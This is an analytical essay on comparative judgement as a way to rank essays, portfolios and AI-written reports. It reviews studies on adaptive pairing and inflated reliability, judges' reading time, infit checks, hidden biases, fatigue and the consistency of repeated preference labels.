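Pollitt replied that these simulations did not resemble real judging. To settle this, Bramley and a colleague, Sylvia Vitello, compared the two methods on 150 English essays from GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at 16. The essays averaged about 500 words, according to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*. Eighteen examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs, with about 14 comparisons per essay, and sixteen others judged random pairs, with about 13.

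The first panel also compared 20 of the essays with one another in nearly every possible pairing. Because the program did not choose these pairs, the comparisons showed how much adaptive pairing had stretched the scale. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports the results.

| Method | SSR |
|---|---|
| Adaptive pairing, as reported by the program | .97 |
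| Adaptive pairing, checked against the full set of pairs | .82 |
| Random pairing | .70 |

They later revised the last two figures to .84 and .72, which doesn't affect the argument. Most, but not all, of the apparent advantage of adaptive pairing was an artefact. By the formula above, random pairing would have needed about 26 comparisons per essay to reach .82. Adaptive pairing used 14, which at face value saves nearly half the comparisons.

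There are two reasons to be cautious about the increase in reliability from .70 to .82. First, different examiners made the adaptive and the random comparisons, and one panel may simply have agreed more than the other. Second, the higher reliability brought no visible gain in validity. Vitello and Bramley compared both rankings with the Principal Examiner's marks for the same essays and for another essay by the same pupils, and the ranking from random pairs correlated slightly better with those marks. The difference is too small to show that random pairing is better, but a real increase in reliability should have made the adaptive ranking correlate better.

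Other evidence confirms that the reported figures can't be compared directly. Among the sessions Kinnear and colleagues collected, scale separation reliability (SSR) averaged .92 for adaptive sessions and .85 for non-adaptive sessions with a similar range of comparisons per piece. It isn't possible to determine from these averages how much of the gap reflects a real difference in reliability.

A better test is to have a second panel judge the same work. Kimbell describes a test that the software's developers ran with the International Baccalaureate, in which two teams of judges separately compared the same theory of knowledge essays. SSR was .95, but the two rankings correlated at only .64. In two studies of mathematics that used the same software, SSR was around .9 and the rankings correlated at .86 and .87. The inflation evidently varies with the material, and it was worse for the open-ended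 essays, which are more like AI-written reports than mathematics scripts are.

### The developers' redesign

Digital Assess, the company that then ran the software, investigated and accepted the criticism. Two of its researchers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, simulated exercises with 100 pieces and 40 rounds, varying the spread of quality and how closely the program matched the pieces. Kimbell reports that they found SSR too high in the early rounds under every condition they tried. Close matching inflated SSR further when judges discriminated poorly between pieces.

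They recommended keeping the two pieces in a pair at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart, whereas the original program had aimed for 0.67. They also recommended not trusting SSR until after at least 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5 logits, or 12 with a gap of 2.5. Bramley told Kimbell that the 1.5-logit gap was sensible and that 15 rounds should remove the inflation. An SSR above .9 would take 20 rounds. RM Education, which later bought the software, has built these rules into its current product.

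However, the redesign gives up most of the efficiency. At a spread of 1.9 logits, which Bramley considered realistic, random pairs yield about 0.125 units of information on average. A pair 1.5 logits apart yields 0.149, only about a fifth more, and a pair 2.5 logits apart yields 0.070, less than the random average. Rangel-Smith and Lynch found that adaptive pairing could reach a given true reliability ten rounds sooner than random pairing, but only where judges discriminated very sharply. They represented expert judges by a spread of 6.6 logits, at which a piece one standard deviation above average would win more than 99% of its comparisons with an average piece.

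The dispute is therefore about how far apart the pieces are. Random pairing wastes most of the experts' time if they can separate the pieces that sharply, but if the true figure is closer to 1.9 logits, adaptive pairing saves little once the safeguards are in place. Bramley asked Kimbell whether adaptivity was worthwhile at all, since random pairing gives a secure result after a few more rounds. Kimbell replied that adaptivity is a matter of degree and that organisers should adjust it to suit the task. No More Marking had already stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own.

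### Correcting the scores afterwards

Hamilton and Tawn regret this retreat and try to remove the inflation statistically. Software for comparative judgement usually pulls extreme scores towards the middle, partly so that pieces that win or lose every comparison get finite scores. The most common correction depends on a piece's share of wins. This works for random pairs, since good pieces win most of their comparisons. Under adaptive pairing, a good piece is compared with other good pieces and wins only about half the time, so the correction barely changes its score.

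One proposed correction is based on a piece's estimated chance of beating every other piece in the set, including those it was never compared with. The correction was tested on the data from Bramley and Vitello's experiment. If a correction works, the adaptive comparisons should give about the same spread of scores as all the comparisons combined.

| Correction | Standard deviation from adaptive pairs | From random pairs | From all comparisons |
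|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | not available | 1.52 |
| Usual one, based on share of wins | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Based on chance of beating every other piece | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| The same, but stronger | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The proposed correction removes most of the stretching, but no single strength suits both adaptive and random pairs. The strength that works best for adaptive pairs shrinks the scores from random pairs too much.

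Their second method avoids that choice. It treats the estimated scores as true and simulates the whole exercise 40 times, including how the pairs were chosen. It then measures how far the simulations stretch the scores on average and subtracts that amount from the original estimates. In tests with 100 simulated pieces and 20 Swiss rounds, this brought the bias close to zero. The method requires the exact pairing rule, and Hamilton and Tawn could not obtain the one used for the essays, so they could not try it on that data.

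### Comparing new pieces with old ones

Another remedy is to compare new pieces only with pieces whose scores are already fixed. A lucky win can then raise the new piece's score, but it can't change the other scores. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer tested this with their economics essays. They took 20 essays out of the ranking, fixed the scores of the other 140, and had examiners place the 20 back using ten comparisons per essay. The program chose opponents whose scores were close to each essay's current estimate.

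When the fixed scores came from the full set of comparisons (SSR .91), the 20 essays had a spread of 2.23 logits, close to the earlier 2.15. When the fixed scores came from an early stage (SSR .50), the spread rose to more than 3 logits. The reference pieces therefore need reliable scores, and the researchers recommend an SSR of at least .80. Their own reference ranking took about 2,400 comparisons, mostly by the same examiners who later placed the 20 essays, so the test is weak evidence of how a new panel would do.

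The initial work of building a reference set is worthwhile only if the set is reused. An exam board could use it for the same task every year. A developer could give each new version of a model the same research question and place its report on a scale of earlier reports with ten or twenty comparisons. But if the new reports are all better than everything in the reference set, they will win every comparison and the scale will no longer separate them.

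### When to stop

An organiser can also save comparisons by stopping early for pieces whose scores are already precise. In *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement*, Gürel, Şahin and colleagues (2025) stopped comparing a piece once its standard error fell to 0.40 logits or it had been compared 40 times. For writing by 50 students, this gave an SSR of .89 and correlations above .70 with scores from two kinds of rubric.

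The rule spreads precision more evenly, but it still needs many comparisons. One comparison provides at most 0.25 units of information, so however the pairs are chosen, a standard error of 0.40 takes at least 25 comparisons per piece, and a standard error of 0.30 takes at least 45.

The model of Jayasinghe and colleagues can also choose which pairs to compare. It estimates how much each possible comparison is likely to improve the ranking and picks the best one. They tested several definitions of "improve" on artificial data. Picking the pairs whose order was most uncertain worked best when the comparison results contained little or moderate noise. When the results were very noisy, a rule that aimed to separate the scores gave better rankings. They also prove that the scores converge on the true ones under adaptive pairing, as long as the program still picks some pairs at random.

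Replacing 30% of the choices with coin tosses did little harm to the ranking in a moderately noisy setting. Careless judges are therefore less of a threat than they might seem, but this result doesn't extend to errors that judges share.

### Shortlists and leaderboards

Many users of pairwise comparison don't need a reliable score for every piece. A developer who wants the best of forty reports doesn't need to know whether a report came 31st or 35th. With a budget of 400 comparisons, the developer could spend 200 on random pairs, which gives each report 10 comparisons, and then drop the lower half. The other 200 would give each of the remaining twenty reports 20 more. Some reports will get through the first stage by luck, so the final order should be based only on the second stage. The main risk is dropping the best report because of bad luck in the first stage. A clearly superior report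 is unlikely to finish in the lower half after ten comparisons, but the best report could if all forty are close in quality.

Directing votes towards close rivals makes sense on an AI leaderboard for a similar reason. Visitors care most about the few models at the top, which are hard to separate. If one model beats another 55% of the time, its lead is 0.2 logits, and it takes about 400 direct votes before that lead is twice its standard error. Votes comparing either model with a much weaker one help very little. The inflation seen in school exercises should be negligible for models with tens of thousands of votes, since luck averages out.

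New entrants are more exposed. A model with 50 votes has a standard error of at least 0.28 logits, and if it wins its first few comparisons, the program will start pairing it with the leaders. Its score can then be too extreme, for the same reasons as the scores of the sixteen equal reports. The same risk applies to small private evaluations, such as a company comparing the work of ten AI agents using 15 expert votes for each. Adaptive pairing would put those results in the range where SSR was least trustworthy.

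A leaderboard can guard against this by choosing some of its pairs at random and publishing which ones they were. Anyone could then estimate the scores from the random pairs alone and check whether the gaps between models shrink, much as comparing against the full set of pairs showed the stretching in the essay experiment. If the leaderboard also published its pairing rule, they could apply the correction by simulation that Hamilton and Tawn propose.

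## How judges read long work, and what they skip

To compare two long reports properly, a judge has to read the first, remember it while reading the second, weigh their different strengths and then choose. The scoring program receives only the choice, so one made after ten seconds counts as much as one made after an hour of reading.

### Reading time

In Vitello and Bramley's experiment, examiners took 3.5 minutes on average to compare two 500-word essays. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, Tom Benton and Tom Gallacher calculate that this is about 300 words a minute, close to a good reader's normal speed on screen. The examiners therefore had time to read both essays in full, but little time to reread them.

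Teachers in other exercises have worked much faster. In *Judging GCSE English*, Wheadon (2018) reported a median of 23 seconds per pair for schools working with No More Marking. If those essays were also about 500 words long, the teachers were reading almost 3,000 words a minute, which Benton and Gallacher did not find credible. They suggested that the essays may have been shorter, or that the teachers may have seen the same essays many times and judged from memory.

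Teachers' memory of essays they had already seen can't explain much of the difference. At the busiest school Wheadon describes, 7 teachers judged the work of 152 pupils. With No More Marking's usual 20 comparisons per essay, each teacher would have seen each essay about three times. More than half the pairs would still have included an essay new to the teacher, and a 500-word essay takes well over a minute to read. Unless the essays were much shorter than that, the teachers must have skimmed many of them.

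The two figures also aren't quite comparable, because one is a mean and the other a median. A few long interruptions can double a mean while barely changing the median. But the short times were not a one-off, since No More Marking now advertises 27 to 34 seconds per decision.

Two 20-page reports at 300 words a page total 12,000 words. Reading them at 300 words a minute takes 40 minutes, not counting any time spent on their sources. At that speed, a judge who decides after five minutes has read at most an eighth of the text.

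### Thirty sports portfolios

The most detailed timings for longer work come from Vidal Rodeiro and Chambers (2022), in *Moderation of non-exam assessments*. They wanted to know whether moderators, who check schools' marking of coursework for exam boards, could do part of that job by comparing portfolios. They chose 30 portfolios from a sports-leadership course, covering the whole range of grades, removed the teachers' marks and comments, and joined each student's documents into one file.

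Six experienced moderators each judged 30 random pairs of portfolios, giving 180 judgements in total and 12 comparisons per portfolio. For each pair, they chose the portfolio that better showed the knowledge, understanding and skills of an effective sports leader. The resulting ranking had an SSR of .76 and correlated at .85 with the portfolios' official marks, both respectable figures for so few comparisons.

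Judges took a median of 2 minutes 23 seconds per pair. The reported mean was 4 minutes 46 seconds, although the judges' individual totals give a mean of just over 4 minutes. Times varied widely between judges. The last two columns of the table show how well each judge's choices fitted the panel's ranking.

| Judge | Median time per pair | Total time for 30 pairs | Infit | Outfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
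| 1 | 2 min 51 s | 5 h | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 3 min 50 s | 2 h 29 min | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 3 min 52 s | 2 h 27 min | 1.04 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 1 min 55 s | 1 h 27 min | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 53 s | 46 min | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 8 s | 8 min | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The software timed everything until a judge submitted a decision, including any breaks. Judge 1's five hours may therefore include a lot of time away from the screen, but Judge 6 can't have read for longer than the recorded eight minutes, which is about 16 seconds for each of the 30 portfolios. Other judges complained that the larger files were slow to load.

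Vidal Rodeiro and Chambers expected each comparison to take about ten minutes, and afterwards they asked the judges whether that was a fair estimate. Of the seven who replied, four said it was about right and two said it was too short. The seventh was the principal moderator, who judged separately. The judges evidently felt they had spent much longer on each pair than they had, so asking judges how carefully they read is a poor substitute for timing them.

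The researchers reasonably suggest that moderators can judge quickly because they are used to scanning portfolios and dipping into them, and so may know where to find the evidence that matters. That could explain spending two or three minutes per pair, but hardly eight seconds.

### What infit and outfit can detect

Researchers often screen judges with infit and outfit, two statistics that compare a judge's choices with the ones the Bradley–Terry scores predict. Suppose the scores give piece A a chance p of beating piece B. Let X be 1 if the judge chooses A and 0 if the judge chooses B. Then X − p measures how surprising the choice was, and over all of the judge's comparisons

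outfit = average of (X − p)²/(p(1 − p))

infit = sum of (X − p)² / sum of p(1 − p)

Infit and outfit should both be about 1 if the judge's choices are as unpredictable as the model expects, and more surprises raise them. When one piece leads by 2 logits, choosing it contributes only 0.14 to the outfit average, while choosing the other contributes 7.4, so a single odd choice can dominate outfit. Infit is steadier because its weighting reduces the influence of less informative responses (Wright and Masters, 1990, *Computation of OUTFIT and INFIT Statistics*), which here are the one-sided pairs.

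*What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?* (Linacre, 2002) gives 0.5 to 1.5 as the useful range for both infit and outfit. Judge 6's infit of 0.53 is within that range, despite a median time of eight seconds. Only Judge 4, who agreed unusually closely with the panel's ranking, had an infit outside it. Vidal Rodeiro and Chambers note that such close agreement is not normally a concern, but Linacre warns that values below 0.5 may produce misleadingly high reliability coefficients. Five of the six judges had an outfit below 0.5.

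This check measures only agreement with the consensus, so a judge who barely reads can pass it. The portfolios covered every grade, so many pairs must have been very unequal, and a glance at the amount of detail may often have been enough to pick the panel's favourite. Each of the six judges also supplied a sixth of the choices behind the scores, which pulled the predictions used to check that judge towards the judge's own decisions.

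The check is even weaker when the pieces are similar in quality. The next table shows the average infit of a judge who tosses a coin for every pair, calculated from the earlier values of p(1 − p) for random pairs. The calculation assumes this judge's choices do not affect the scores.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Average infit of a coin-tosser |
|---|---|
| 2 logits | 3.2 |
| 1.5 logits | 2.4 |
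| 1 logit | 1.7 |
| 0.5 logits | 1.2 |

A judge who chooses at random is easy to detect when the pieces differ widely in quality. When their spread is only 0.5 logits, the same judge would usually pass the infit check, because the statistical model predicts nearly random choices even from a careful judge. Forty competent reports from strong AI models could easily be that close, in which case an acceptable infit would be no evidence that the judge had opened them.

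### Scanning and careful reading

A judge can decide quickly without being careless. In *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements* (Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut, 2025), eight teachers thought aloud while comparing short English texts by Austrian secondary pupils. Six checked both texts for obvious features, read the first, and then read the second while comparing it with the first. The other two scanned both texts for key passages and decided quickly. One of these two said only "The next two: clearly the right one" before moving on.

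In 15 minutes with the longer of two types of text, the two scanners judged 16 and 17 pairs, while the careful readers judged between 7 and 11. A year earlier, in the first phase of the project, both scanners had been among the fastest and most reliable judges. They seem to have read closely only when a pair needed it, since they slowed down when the difference was not obvious and then often went through content, organisation, grammar and vocabulary in turn.

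That strategy suits short texts written for a fixed task. The Austrian pupils had to cover a few set points, and a teacher could check for those at a glance. A report on replacing water mains has no set points to check for, and its recommendation may depend on one assumption in the middle. A judge who scans the report can tell whether it looks thorough, but not whether that assumption is sound.

Once the second text looked clearly better or worse, even some of the careful readers stopped reading it in full and looked for passages to support their decision. The careful readers also did not always reread a text they had seen before. With a one-page text, they missed a few sentences at most. A judge who does the same with 20-page reports could skip most of the second one, and might never reach a strong analysis that follows a weak introduction.

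Examiners often read very differently from how the organisers intended. *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?* (Leech and Chambers, 2022) describes ten examiners who ranked physical education exam scripts, four at a time. Their instructions were to judge each script as a whole and not to re-mark it. Nine still assessed all or nearly all the questions. Three added up marks, and one of those three never compared scripts with each other. The examiners knew that a researcher was watching, which may have made them more thorough than usual.

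Two of the sports-portfolio judges differed in the same way. One scrolled through both portfolios together and kept a running impression of which was better. The other took each learning objective in turn and decided which band of the mark scheme each portfolio had reached. The second judge was scoring each portfolio and then comparing the scores, but the recorded choices would not show this difference in method.

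Re-marking is slow and gives up the supposed advantage of direct comparison, but it makes judges look at every part of the work. A judge who forms an overall impression can finish without reading the most important section. Judges comparing long AI reports can do the same, and they usually lack a mark scheme that experienced judges know by heart.

### Remembering the first piece

A judge can't read two reports at once, so every comparison relies partly on memory. In *Comparing music recordings using Pairwise Comparative Judgement*, Chambers, Walland and Ireland (2024) tested an extreme case with GCSE music coursework from 150 students, who had each submitted a performance and a composition. Fifteen specialists each judged 80 pairs of performances and 80 pairs of compositions, so each piece was compared 16 times.

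Some judges comparing recordings could not remember the first well enough after listening to the second. Several took notes, and one complained that the work was dull without the note-taking that marking involves. Chambers and colleagues point out that this problem had not appeared in studies of written work, because judges can remind themselves of a script's content with a quick look. With a recording, they have to play it again.

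Long written reports fall in between. Skimming a 20-page report again will remind a judge of its topics and layout, but not of how well it supported a claim on page 14. Finding that page also takes effort. One music judge had to scroll through the score to reach a cover sheet at the end, and some students had submitted about 60 pages. Agentic output can be more like the recordings, since a judge may have to run a program again to recall how it behaved.

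A judge is more likely to remember that a report was clear or had impressive charts than to remember the exact conditions attached to its main estimate. Judges who compare reports from memory will therefore tend to rely more on general impressions than on details, even when they have read both reports in full. None of these studies measured that effect, though the music judges' notes suggest the judges knew they were losing information.

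### Weighing unlike strengths

After reading both responses, a judge may find that each is better in a different way. Judges comparing music students' performances faced the same problem. One student played an easy piece fluently, while another played a much harder piece with hesitations. Some performances were accurate but emotionless, and others were expressive but out of tune. The judges disagreed about which differences made comparison difficult. One found it easy to compare pieces of unequal difficulty, while another called this the biggest challenge.

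Judges were asked who performed with better control, expression and interpretation, taking difficulty into account. Under pressure to choose, they sometimes used reasons that were not part of the task. One judge, comparing a polished rap performance with an alto saxophone solo, chose the saxophonist partly because learning an instrument takes longer. Another worried about having been harsher on drummers. The recorded choice does not show whether the judge followed the criteria.

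Judges of exam scripts face a milder form of the same difficulty. Leech and Chambers also surveyed 108 judges across a range of subjects. English examiners often met pairs in which one student had done better at reading and the other at writing. A mark scheme settles such cases by giving each question a fixed number of marks. Without one, each judge has to decide what matters most, and judges may disagree. One examiner combined a count of correct answers with "a bit of gut instinct".

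Judges consider several qualities at once. In *When teachers compare argumentative texts*, 27 teachers wrote 596 explanations of their choices between student essays. The explanations contained 2,054 comments on aspects of text quality, or about three and a half each, so these teachers were not judging on tidiness alone. Not every explanation covered every important aspect, and an explanation written afterwards may leave out something that influenced the choice.

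Chambers and colleagues suggest that there may be a "difference ceiling", beyond which two pieces are too different to compare validly. Reports by different AI models could come close to it. Asked about the same water mains, one model might write a cost analysis and another a survey of what other cities have done. Two engineers could read both reports carefully and still disagree about which is better, because one wants cost figures and the other wants examples from other cities. A more precise question might resolve their disagreement, but further reading would not.

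### Which pairs feel difficult

Judges usually say the final choice is straightforward, and 12 of the 15 music specialists were confident or very confident in theirs. In *The Complexity of Assessing Student Work Using Comparative Judgment*, van Daal and colleagues (2017) studied how that feeling relates to the choices judges make. They asked judges to rate the difficulty of each comparison on a seven-point scale right after making it. Forty-nine judges compared two sets of essays by Flemish students, and 13 teachers compared pages from visual-arts portfolios.

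The researchers called a choice accurate if it matched the final ranking by all the judges. By this definition, about a fifth of the choices in each of the three sets were inaccurate. Careful judges could produce about that many, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the lower-scoring piece will win about 21% of randomly chosen pairs in a set with a spread of 1.5 logits.

When judges chose the higher-ranked piece, they found the comparison easier the further apart the two pieces were in the ranking, but when they chose the lower-ranked piece, they tended to find it difficult whatever the gap. So a judge who picked a much lower-ranked essay had often felt some doubt. The essay may have had an unusual strength that most other judges valued less, or the judge may have become confused.

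*The Complexity of Comparative Judgments in Assessing Argumentative Writing* found the same pattern without relying on judges' own accounts. In this 2021 eye-tracking study, teachers compared ten pairs of essays while a camera measured the size of their pupils, which widen with mental effort. Teachers with more assessment experience showed less effort. The evidence is limited because only 16 of the 23 teachers produced usable data and no essay was longer than a page.

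These findings suggest asking judges how difficult each comparison was and giving the difficult pairs to another judge. But difficulty ratings are a weak signal, since accuracy and the distance between the pieces together explained only 9% to 15% of their variation in van Daal and colleagues' data. This approach would also miss errors that judges share, because a judge who doesn't notice that a cost estimate is wrong has no reason to find the comparison difficult.

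### Handwriting and blank answers

Judges can also respond to features that should not count. To test this, Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, had the ten physical education examiners whom Leech and Chambers describe judge altered exam scripts. Volunteers copied out two versions of each of 40 scripts by hand. The versions differed in only one feature, and the change should not have raised the script's mark. The study used ten scripts to test each feature, and no examiner saw both versions of the same script.

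| Change to the script | Effect on its score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neater appearance, without crossings-out | +0.19 logits | −1.3 to +1.7 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +0.25 logits | −0.5 to +1.0 |
| Easier handwriting | +0.93 logits | 0.0 to +1.9 |
| Blank spaces in place of wrong answers | −1.04 logits | −1.9 to −0.2 |

Chambers and Cunningham conclude that appearance and spelling did not seem to influence the examiners. But they used only ten scripts per feature, and based on confidence intervals calculated from their published standard errors, the experiment could have missed an effect of appearance as large as the one it found for handwriting. The handwriting result is itself borderline, and came from scripts that were unusually hard to read.

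The clearest result is that examiners penalized blank answers more than wrong ones, although both earn no marks. Replacing wrong answers with blanks lowered a script's score by the equivalent of about five marks out of 60. A script with blanks would win only about 26% of the time against an otherwise equal script with wrong answers. An earlier experiment with chemistry scripts found an effect in the same direction, worth about two marks, but it was not statistically significant. Examiners can see a blank at a glance but have to read an answer to know that it is wrong.

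The usual checks again showed no problem, with every examiner's infit between 0.59 and 0.98 and an SSR of .80. A judge who marks down blank answers fits the consensus if most other judges do the same. Chambers and Cunningham call this a hidden bias, because comparative judgement leaves no record of why a script lost and nobody can correct for it afterwards.

The layout of AI-written reports may influence judges much as handwriting does. Both of the judges whom researchers observed assessing sports portfolios said they much preferred diagrams or bullet points to large amounts of text. AI models can add diagrams and bullet points whether or not the content needs them. Such preferences may matter more as reports get longer, because a judge who can't read everything has to rely on whatever is easiest to see. They may also counteract any general preference for longer work.

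The penalty for blanks could do more harm. Suppose one report on the water mains says that no reliable cost data exist for the oldest pipes, while another gives a precise figure with no sound basis. A judge can easily see the gap in the first report but has to investigate the figure in the second to discover the problem. Judges may penalise an explained gap less than an empty answer space, but this experiment did not test that. If they penalise both in the same way, their preference labels will train a reward model to score an invented figure above an honest admission that the data are missing.

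## Fatigue, drift and repeat consistency

A judge who studies every page at nine in the morning may be looking mainly at the headings by four. Organisers tend to use "fatigue" for four different changes in how judges work over a day: a change of pace, more random choices, a drifting standard and a growing reliance on shortcuts. Some of these do little harm to a ranking, but the most harmful one is hard to see in the data.

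### Four changes that look like fatigue

Pace is the easiest to observe, because judging software records how long each choice takes, but it is harder to interpret. Judges may slow down because they are tired. They may speed up because they have stopped reading properly, or because they have learned the task and seen many of the pieces before.

A tired judge may choose at random more often. Suppose a rested judge picks the better of two reports 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2 logits. If the judge starts choosing at random for a quarter of the pairs, the figure falls to about 79% and the apparent gap to 1.3 logits. The judge's later choices would then contradict the panel's ranking more often than the earlier ones. Random errors make a ranking less precise but favour no particular kind of report, so extra comparisons can make up for them.

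Adaptive pairing can produce a similar pattern without fatigue, because later pairs are closer in quality and their results are less predictable. An analyst looking for fatigue therefore has to account for how close each pair was.

A judge's standard can drift, becoming harsher or more lenient, which matters when judges score one piece at a time. If a judge becomes 6 points harsher over an eight-hour day, an essay that would have scored 62 at the start scores 56 at the end. In a comparison, the added harshness lowers both pieces, so only the drift between the two readings affects the result. At a steady rate, that is a quarter of a point for reports read 20 minutes apart. An outstanding report in the previous pair may also make the next two look weak, but this mostly cancels too if it affects both about equally.

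Growing reliance on shortcuts does not cancel, because it changes how much each quality counts. Suppose a judge considers the strength of a report's evidence, e, and the quality of its presentation, p. The weight on evidence, w, and the judge's severity, s, both change with the time of day, t. The judge's impression of report A is

w(t) · e_A + (1 − w(t)) · p_A − s(t)

and A's lead over B is

w(t) · (e_A − e_B) + (1 − w(t)) · (p_A − p_B)

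Comparing two responses cancels out a judge's severity, but not the weight the judge gives each criterion. Suppose A is 2 logits better on evidence and B is 2 logits better on presentation. A rested judge who gives evidence a weight of 0.75 and presentation 0.25 puts A ahead by 1 logit and chooses it 73% of the time. If those weights have swapped by late afternoon, B leads by 1 logit and the judge chooses A 27% of the time.

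If all the judges tire in this way, their afternoon choices still agree with each other, so SSR won't necessarily fall. An analyst could detect the change by counting a visible feature, such as headings or charts, and testing whether it predicts wins better late in a session than early.

### The seagull studies

RM Compare, which sells software for adaptive judging, summarises a 2025 study by Jeffrey Buckley and Caiwei Zhu in its post *How to enjoy fries on the beach, undisturbed by seagulls*. In the study, 20 industrial designers compared over 200 portfolios by school pupils, who had designed solutions to the problem in the title. Judges averaged about 50 seconds per choice and took no longer over difficult pairs than easy ones. Most kept a steady speed and reliability over dozens of choices, and the few who showed signs of tiring did not all change in the same way.

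The company concludes that fatigue rarely limits the quality of assessment, but its post gives no figures for how much any judge changed. It also quotes the researchers' warning that their results come from one task and one sample.

*A holistic look at creativity* (Zhu, Buckley and colleagues, 2025) describes the same design task in more detail, with 20 judges and work by 201 pupils, though these may not be the same judging sessions. The judges were students or recent graduates of a master's programme in design, and the software paired the work at random. Each judge made 101 choices between sketches of a finished design, then 101 between sheets of brainstormed ideas. The typical times were longer, at 73 seconds per choice for sketches and 69 seconds for sheets of ideas, so each set took roughly two hours.

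The judges explained their first 15 and last 15 choices in each set, and the researchers sorted the reasons into categories such as novelty, usability and feasibility. This comes closer to testing for shortcuts than timing does, because it can reveal changes in what judges valued. When comparing sketches, judges mentioned novelty more often at the end and feasibility less often. Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several categories, though the fall in feasibility came close (p = .054). The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the criteria stayed the same. The judges had to pick the more creative design, so a shift towards novelty could even mean they were getting better at the task.

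The study could easily have missed fatigue. For each choice the researchers analysed, judges wrote roughly 40 words, which gave the judges a reason to look carefully at that pair. The analysis left out the 71 choices in between, when a bored judge had less reason to read closely. And because everyone judged the sketches first, the study can't separate the effect of fatigue from the difference between sketches and brainstormed ideas.

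Zhu and colleagues point out that raters using rubrics can drift from their original standards over time, which is a known problem, but that studies of comparative judgement have rarely checked for it.

RM Compare's *Understanding time to judgement and workload* also says that judges speed up as a session goes on, and that fast judges seem no more likely to be misfits. This is some evidence that fast judges aren't choosing at random, but much weaker evidence that they aren't taking shortcuts, since the moderator who typically took eight seconds per pair of sports portfolios also fitted the panel's ranking.

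### Ninety comparisons of law exams

Evidence from longer texts is less comforting. In *Beyond reliability* (Egelandsdal and Færstad, 2026), nine experienced examiners each made 90 comparisons between law exam papers, drawn from a set of 107 that already had official grades. Several examiners called the work "mechanical" or "mentally tiring", and some admitted reading only parts of the papers.

The 48 tax-law papers were typically 3,500 to 4,000 words long. Reading all of them once at 300 words a minute would take about ten hours. The four tax examiners had median times of about 2, 8.5, 12 and 22 minutes per pair, including time spent writing a short reason for each choice. At 2 minutes a pair, 90 comparisons take three hours, so the fastest examiner almost certainly didn't read every paper in full. The climate-law papers were shorter, and the examiners did not have to give reasons. Four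 of those five examiners had medians of about a minute and a half or less, including two with medians of about 20 seconds.

SSR was still high, at .85 for tax law and .89 for climate law. But when the researchers turned the rankings into grades, the papers that gained a grade differed in style from those that lost one. An experienced examiner reviewed both groups for patterns. Of the 26 papers that did better in the comparisons, 13 were notably fluent and readable and 4 were notably hard to read. Of the 25 that did worse, 17 lacked fluency and none was notably fluent. One tax paper, whose strongest parts came at the beginning, rose from a C to an A although two reviewers found its legal reasoning superficial.

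These results are consistent with examiners often reading the opening and judging the presentation. They don't show that fatigue was the cause, because the examiners may have read that way from the first pair, and Egelandsdal and Færstad did not compare early choices with late ones. The software logs each decision, so it would be useful to compare each examiner's first 30 choices with their last 30, allowing for the closer pairs that adaptive pairing produces later on.

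A stronger test would give the same pairs to some judges at the start of a shift and to others at the end, and would vary the shift length and the breaks. None of these studies did this. More broadly, Buckley and Kimbell (2026) acknowledge in *Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that much research on the method has left the mental process behind the choices "largely implicit". They have built an open platform that records more of that process.

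### Asking the same judge twice

A judge who sees the same pair again may choose differently, even when rested. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with people who chose between two AI responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one response in each pair drew on stored information about the person. Three days after the first session, ten of them judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

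| First choice | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People were judging answers to their own questions, so lack of expertise can't explain the changes. The remaining 32% includes switches to "about the same" as well as reversals.

A repeat rate of 68% sounds worse than it is. Suppose someone prefers one response with probability p on any given day, and the two choices are independent. Leaving ties aside, the chance of choosing the same response twice is

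p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time repeats only about two choices in three. By the same formula, the repeat rates for slight and strong preferences correspond to picking the favourite about 71% and 85% of the time. Slight preferences are noisy labels, but they still contain some information.

The sample is too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable. The two rates differ by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22, even before accounting for the fact that each person supplied several pairs. The researchers nonetheless dropped the slight preferences and built their reward model on the 291 strong ones. This probably gives cleaner labels, but it also removes many of the close pairs, which a developer most needs to settle when comparing strong models.

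Repeat rates are also a useful benchmark for agreement between people. If choices are independent, two judges can't agree with each other more often than they agree, on average, with themselves. So if their average repeat rate is 68%, an agreement rate of 65% is close to the maximum.

A judge's habit of choosing one side raises measured consistency when a pair is repeated in the same layout and lowers it when the responses swap sides. Suppose a judge chooses the left-hand response 70% of the time when two responses are equally good. The judge will pick the same response on a repeat 58% of the time if the layout is unchanged, but only 42% of the time if the sides are swapped.

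*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which eight people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs a second time, at least 12 items after the first, with the sides reversed. Across the 24 repeats, people gave exactly the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No rating moved by more than one point.

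People were more consistent here than in the ChatGPT test, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. People were rating similarity, which doesn't require deciding which response is better. They also repeated the ratings within the same session, so some may have remembered their earlier ones. The two rounds took about an hour in total, or about 43 seconds per item.

Qiu and colleagues also hid pairs in which both responses were identical. Judges gave these pairs the top similarity score in 46 of 48 ratings. This check catches judges who aren't looking at the screen, but not those who only glance at the responses. When judges must choose the better response, identical pairs are more useful for measuring side preference, since an unbiased judge should pick each side about half the time.

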